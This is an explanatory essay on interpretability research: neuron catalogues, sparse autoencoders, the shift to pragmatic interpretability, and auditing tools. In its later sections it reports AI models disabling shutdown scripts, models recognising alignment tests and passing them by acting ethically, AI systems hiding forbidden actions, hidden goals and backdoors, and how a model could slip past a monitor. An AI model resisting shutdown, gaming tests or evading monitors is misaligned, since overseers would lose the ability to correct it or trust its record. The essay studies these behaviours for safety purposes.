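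The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which raised the loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored:

recovery = (loss without the neuron − loss with predicted activity) / (loss without the neuron − lowest loss that restoring could reach)

The 73% is a share of the improvement from the best possible restoration, not of the total damage from removing the neuron. In a hypothetical case where the loss is 3.00 normally, 3.10 without the neuron and 3.02 with the best possible restoration, recovering 73% reduces the loss by 0.058, which is only 58% of the total damage. The figure also applies to replacing one neuron at a time. If every neuron ran on predicted values, the errors would affect one another, and we can't infer from the 73% how much of the model's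 behaviour would survive.

Texts written from the agents' descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to allow this, so it is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates these neurons most strongly, but it doesn't show that they cover everything else the neurons respond to.

All these results depend on the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so researchers should test them on unusual inputs. It suggests inputs such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour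 better than reading the prompt alone does.

### What neurons contribute

Researchers can also describe what a neuron adds to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap did when they studied how models recall facts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute one concept at its positive pole and another at its negative pole, but never both on the same token.

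They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers an old objection that layers represent concepts differently, so each would need its own dictionary. If one dictionary works for most layers, a catalogue of neurons is much easier to write and use.

To read the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words a direction inside the model will make more likely later on. The lens averages this effect over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of those tokens add a lot of noise, and that an improved version that mostly discards them reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Some of the meanings assigned to neurons may therefore change as the lens improves.

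The descriptions are already useful, even without an account of the whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

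### A smaller share, but a larger number

Goodfire's 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small independent study, tested 23 open models from more than four families, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which here means models without experts:

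| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each neuron had a perfect 15-word description, someone reading 250 words a minute would get through 1,000 descriptions an hour. Reading about the neurons behind one token would take 14 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286 hours, or about seven working weeks, for the largest. A paragraph contains a hundred or more tokens, so it would take longer, though not proportionally, because many neurons would recur.

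The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its explanation is shorter relative to its size, but this is little help to a person who has to read it. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of neurons. 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs, while 286,000 form about 41 billion, roughly 400 times as many. Many of these pairs will have no meaningful connection, but researchers have to find out which ones do.

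The comparison may exaggerate the growth. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them less absolute error. The study also kept the most active neurons, which aren't necessarily the most important, so a better selection might need fewer. The figure of 286,000 neurons is consistent with the 200 for verb agreement, because those 200 only had to reproduce one choice between two words, with every other neuron held at its average value.

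The study raises two further objections to Goodfire's result. Goodfire left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

The other objection is that the router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in numbers even if they respond to almost everything they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's own sorting did. This suggests that much of their apparent clarity comes from the router, so an explanation would have to cover the router too. The study didn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the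 choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### Why a catalogue is not an explanation

A catalogue describes each neuron separately, but the model's answer depends on how they work together. Suppose neuron A is 1 when the text is about Texas and neuron B is 1 when it asks for a capital. A third neuron might compute

ReLU(A + B − 1.5) or ReLU(A + B − 0.5)

The first is active only when both conditions hold, while the second is active when at least one does. The descriptions of A and B are the same in both cases. A description of the third neuron would help, but in a real model thousands of contributions add up, and the model's answer depends on their sizes. This is why the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for addition neurons couldn't predict the model's mistakes, even though most of the neurons fitted a rule.

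Describing the connections takes much more space than describing the neurons. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them as well. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80%.

General descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a particular circuit. In a follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back in the text a neuron's causes lie. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can be distant too. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

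ADAG, their automated system, therefore describes each neuron by two lists for each prompt: how much each input token drove the neuron, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. It then groups neurons whose lists are similar. If a is the similarity of the first lists and b that of the second, the combined score is

2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Their combined score is 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5, which might be high enough to put them in the same group.

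A language model then describes each group, and the system scores the descriptions by simulation, as in the 2023 project. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted what drives a group about as well as human-written ones (0.77 against 0.78), and predicted the group's effects on the answer better (0.81 against 0.65). The system also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice, and changing their activity changed the model's behaviour. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

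Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method, in which a language model reads descriptions of the components in a graph and sorts them into groups. These groups were as interpretable as those made by people, by automated measures. The model found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Patel et al. then used the method to annotate 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text, and another language model selected the interesting ones for people to review. This saves a great deal of labour, since Anthropic's researchers had needed a few hours for each graph, but people no longer see the graphs that the model doesn't select.

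### Agents that run the experiments

Grouping and labelling components doesn't test what they do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used an agent called HyVE to do that testing. HyVE examines the activity of each component in a known circuit, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code to test the proposal. If the test fails, HyVE proposes another role. Finally, it describes what the whole circuit does.

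The researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, so they could compare its results with correct answers. One of these transformers does the same letter-x task as the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. One of its components marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks.

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. The highest accuracy was 79% for sorting components into five types and 83% for identifying the overall task. The written descriptions of components were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. Stronger models usually proposed sensible roles for components but often failed to test them properly. Some test plans were incomplete, and some code didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

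Even the 83% is little evidence that the agent can explain how components combine, because the circuits had fewer than two components on average. The agent also saw examples of the inputs and outputs, from which a capable model might guess the task without examining the components. A circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B was a more realistic test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. In every case, the researchers had supplied the circuit.

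For most circuits in ordinary models, nobody has a list of correct answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits, including the GPT-2 name circuit, with those that human researchers had published. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with the human ones, but no better than those the same model gave in one pass from a fixed set of results.

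The comparison was unreliable for two reasons. First, Claude seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Second, the published explanations weren't always right. Researchers had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower for contradicting the published explanation.

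Haklay and colleagues propose judging descriptions by whether components with the same described function are interchangeable in the model. This test doesn't need an expert's answer to compare against, so researchers could apply it to circuits that nobody has explained. But it would miss some mistakes, because a group of heads could be interchangeable and still have the wrong description.

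## Two laboratories change what they ask of interpretability

In the earlier cases, researchers chose a behaviour and explained as much of it as they could. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete explanation as its goal. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Both teams now start from a safety problem and look for whatever understanding would help solve it.

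Researchers use the term "ambitious interpretability" for the old aim of understanding networks completely. The new aim, "pragmatic interpretability", is to answer a particular safety question using any method that works, even one that never looks inside the model.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Members of their team had studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and how Pythia recalls facts about athletes. They write that they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, both their own and other people's.

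Some of the obstacles they list are familiar. Self-repair makes ablations hard to trust, and models built to be readable cost too much to compete with leading ones. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. These errors can't be only noise, because a larger dictionary picks up concepts that had been part of them.

Newer obstacles arise because current models write long chains of thought (reasoning in words before an answer), use tools and act over many steps. The model picks each token it writes at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and then reads that token back as input. Gradients can't pass through a random choice, so methods that trace a single token don't extend easily to a whole episode.

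Better models also let safety researchers study behaviour they could previously discuss only in theory, since some models now recognise tests or exploit flaws in how they are scored. Researchers can train a "model organism", a model with a known flaw such as a hidden goal, and check whether an interpretability method finds the flaw.

The team based this decision on its view that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes came from the legible structure, and the team is willing to ignore the rest or limit the harm it could do. Much of the team's disagreement with ambitious researchers is about whether this is safe.

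The team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't say it should stop. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

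The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features, and kept improving that score. But nobody could say what a given reproduction error meant for anything else. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

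The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. One test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. The rival method was a linear probe, which computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the model's activity and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. A probe can also read a few autoencoder features instead of h. The team expected this version to cope better with unfamiliar requests, since a classifier built on recognisable concepts should have less opportunity to rely on accidents of the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that it did worse, and in March 2025 the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

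Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. At least one study is a partial exception. In it, autoencoder features were better for detecting personal information, but worse when the data were only in English.

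A probe has an advantage in such comparisons because researchers train it on exactly the concept they want, while an autoencoder may have no feature for that concept or may split it among several. The probe loses this advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good for generating unexpected hypotheses but poor for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. For example, researchers using autoencoders found, without looking for it, that models represent whether they know facts about a person.

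A later experiment supports the team's doubts about its old measure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can explain much of the variation without finding the true features, just as a map reader can locate a town exactly by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and south-east. Sparsity is supposed to favour the true features, but in this experiment it mostly failed to.

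### Choosing a problem and a test

To avoid repeating the mistake, the team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help make very capable future AI safe. Researchers usually can't test such a goal directly, because the models it concerns don't exist yet. So they choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had made progress.

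One proxy task for finding hidden goals in future systems is to train a model to have a secret goal and ask other researchers, who don't know what it is, to discover it. Anthropic has run such an exercise. The Google DeepMind team admires it but points out that the investigators could search data that included the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. Such a search might not find a goal that no one had planted.

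Proxy tasks can mislead in other ways. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, as the team did when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

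The team read the model's reasoning and found confusion about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They did not go on to examine the model's internal components. The explanation was specific to that model, however. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt.

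Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this procedure, but they try to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They then look for an objective test of what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once, but should then move on.

One exploratory project compared an ordinary language model with a version given extra training in reasoning. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this with a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. This is evidence about what the model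 learned from the extra training, though no one had traced a circuit for it.

Toy networks and GPT-2 small are no longer default places to start, because the team worries that their quirks won't carry over to current models. Anyone who wants to study them needs an especially convincing goal and test.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

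Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activity, or subtracting one, while it runs. They took one pair of prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and calculated

v = activity on the first − activity on the second

During the alignment tests, they then changed the activity h to

h − α · v

where α sets the strength. In an invented example with only two numbers, the activity is (5, 3) on the test prompt and (1, 3) on the other, so v is (4, 0). If the activity during a later test is (6, 2) and α is 1, steering changes it to (2, 2). What the two prompts have in common cancels out, and the second number is left alone.

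With steering, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. If the vector did what the researchers intended, the 0% result had depended at least partly on the model recognising the tests.

The missing circuit matters to that assumption because the vector contains every difference between the two prompts, which may include something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. If so, subtracting it could cause misbehaviour in a model that would never have misbehaved in real use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues raise this possibility, though they don't think it happened here. They also report that several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone in a test scenario. Those vectors may have suppressed only the words and left the awareness intact, or the successful vector may have done more than suppress awareness.

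The 8% is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. Steering only partly removed Sonnet's awareness of being tested, which would make the figure too low, but if the vector itself encouraged misbehaviour, the figure would be too high. The experiment also doesn't show which clues gave the tests away, or how recognising a test changed the model's decision. Anthropic could still learn that a perfect score on these tests was not reassuring, which was what it most needed to know before a release.

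Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. The Google DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that the autoencoders would help.

The example fits the team's recommended procedure less neatly than its role in the argument suggests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help during the work. Searching for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would even have been harmful, since it would have favoured vectors that cause misbehaviour.

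### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change in Anthropic's programme. The team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku were part of that long-term attempt. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues with basic science, including how models generalise from their training and how to describe their thinking at different levels of abstraction.

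One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini wrote, which would not work on a model that wrote nothing revealing. The two teams have moved in the same direction for partly different reasons. In 2025, Google DeepMind stressed how much researchers could learn without looking inside a model, and by late 2026 Anthropic was worried about losing that option.

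Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have done things that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision.

One tool for such questions gives up on components altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activity vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description:

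activity → description in words → rebuilt activity

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, which the researchers checked with other methods. AI agents equipped with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating deliberately misaligned models, and could succeed without access to the training data, the shortcut that weakened the earlier hidden-goal exercise.

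The separate checks matter because the descriptions can be wrong. The first model may infer something plausible that the vector doesn't contain, and researchers can't tell which part of the vector led to which part of the description.

### Neurons as a tool for auditing

The neuron studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program show that a partial explanation in terms of components can also be useful. Descriptions of single neurons are far from explaining a model, but they let an auditor find relevant neurons without labelled examples or extra training. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods.

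For audits, they compared each neuron in a model given extra training with the same neuron in the original, so that an auditor would need to explain only what changed. They applied the comparison to models with three kinds of planted problem: backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The extra training reused functions the neurons already had, which helps explain why descriptions of the original neurons were informative about the new behaviour.

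They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models score poorly on questions about the subject, but Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, through something resembling a backdoor, rather than remove it.

As Nanda had pointed out about methods for editing facts, a model's answers alone can't show whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Here, looking inside the model was useful in practice, even without a full account of how it stores any of the facts, because someone may be able to recover hidden knowledge. It would be much harder to conclude that the knowledge is gone, since an auditor who finds no trace of it may have missed it.

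### The case for understanding anyway

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, published a defence of the ambitious aim a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by printing a few values at a time. The programmer learns a little from each printout and may build up a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Understanding the mechanism would be most valuable when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model behaves well but may be doing so only because it is being watched.

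Gao's other main argument is that people who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will keep working on future models, or at least notice when its conditions no longer hold. If they know only that it worked last time, they may get no warning. For example, nobody has explained how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, so nobody can say in advance whether the steering used on it would work on a model that recognises them in another way. The Google DeepMind team would reply that researchers can try it on each new model, but that works only if they can see when it fails, and a vector that stopped a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them would look like a success.

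Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because simulation tests and causal scrubbing give researchers a score to improve. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. But Gao admits that researchers have little incentive to adopt a stricter test that makes their results look worse. Gao hopes to proceed in stages, with researchers first building an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, then using what they learn to build one like GPT-2.

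One objection to Gao is that full understanding seems unattainable even for a single question, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could overturn it. Someone who settles for a more reliable answer has largely accepted the pragmatic position. The objection is fair about certainty, but it doesn't refute Gao's claim that knowing more of the mechanism makes an answer more reliable.

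Other critics think that choosing projects pragmatically rules out important discoveries. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The same commenter argued that this had already happened in AI, where early researchers tried to understand cognition but the field later put that aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but believes that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

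In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that interpretability work is judged by two standards: how much it helps people understand a model, and how much it improves a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Work inside a model takes more resources than work from outside, but by the second standard it competes directly with less demanding methods that need no understanding. When projects are selected by that standard, the ones that continue are those that beat these methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders may fail by both standards, because their descriptions can't be traced to parts of the model's activity and may report thoughts that the model never had.

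The definition of a proxy task doesn't force this outcome. The team explicitly allows tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what a new intervention will do, and the reasoning hybrid was one such task. But the team also says that ambitious work should be judged by how much it helps with tasks, which is easier to demonstrate for a detector than for an idea. The explanation of modular addition would have had difficulty meeting this standard, because it took a great deal of manual work on a toy network and had no practical use that a simpler method couldn't match.

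The pragmatic programme also depends on results and tools from the ambitious one. The Google DeepMind team's list of interpretability's useful discoveries includes signs that a model plans its rhymes in advance. Anthropic found these signs using transcoders, which researchers had developed while pursuing complete explanations. If every team had adopted the two-week rule in 2022, some of today's standard tools might not exist. That is a good reason for some people to continue with ambitious work, though it doesn't help decide how many should.

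### Can anyone grasp a terabyte?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, doubts that the ambitious aim makes sense at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and a co-author argue that an advanced model's abilities are stored in terabytes of weights, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller and more efficient model should be able to do the same job.

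The essay adds that compression loses exceptions. Much of a model's size may go toward handling cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous cases. The essay also cites interpretability's poor record. For instance, a 2020 study examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, and found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.

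This argument is hard to dispute when it is about summarising a whole model, since going from a terabyte to a kilobyte keeps only one part in a billion. But researchers can explain one behaviour without summarising the whole model. A company's database may take up a terabyte, while the reason the company sent one customer the wrong bill fits in a sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between "is" and "are". A short explanation of that choice wouldn't make the other neurons redundant, because the model uses them for everything else it does.

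It is also doubtful that a short explanation of a model would lead to an efficient one. "Find the shortest route through these 50 cities" describes a task completely, but a program that tried every route would never finish. A network might need millions of weights to store shortcuts that find good routes quickly. A brief description of what that network does would leave out how the shortcuts work.

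The argument still holds for some behaviours that are themselves long lists, such as recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes, and so have no short description. It also holds for whole models. A model with a million distinct behaviours would need a million short explanations, more than anyone could read, which is one reason ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use. The warning about exceptions also applies to single behaviours. An account of how Gemini usually responds to a shutdown instruction may be short and accurate but still omit the one unusual situation in which it resists.

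Hendrycks and his co-author prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following each molecule. They propose representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and use them to monitor or change a model. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was work of this kind, and it succeeded where finer-grained methods were of little help. But a single direction compresses a model even more than a circuit does, so anyone who distrusts circuits because they lose exceptions has the same reason to distrust directions.

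### When part of an explanation is enough

Partial explanations are most useful when something has already gone wrong and someone wants to know why, because the investigator has a definite event to explain and can test a suspected cause by changing it. Once a clearer instruction stopped Gemini from disabling the script, it hardly mattered how its layers had represented the conflict. The main danger is stopping at the first change that prevents the behaviour, since a change to the prompt can do that without addressing what produced it. An investigator should therefore predict what will happen in several new situations, including some where the behaviour would be expected to persist.

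Monitoring requires less knowledge of causes and more evidence of reliability. A probe can be useful even if no one knows why it works, provided researchers have measured its errors on the kind of activity it will face. They need to understand whether its mistakes have something in common. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of forbidden actions, and a model attempts three. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three go unnoticed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the monitor misses every action of a certain type, and the model's three attempts are all of one type, the chance is as high as one in ten. A model that learns which type goes unnoticed could escape detection every time. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, but even a rough account of what the monitor responds to might help researchers do so.

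Ruling something out is much more demanding. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on the chance that an audit would have found the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

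(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

If the audit found 95% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for goals that they plant themselves, but they don't know whether goals that arise in ordinary training are as easy to find. The best reason to want an audit that explains the whole model is that it wouldn't depend on a guess about this, but such an audit is a long way off. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.
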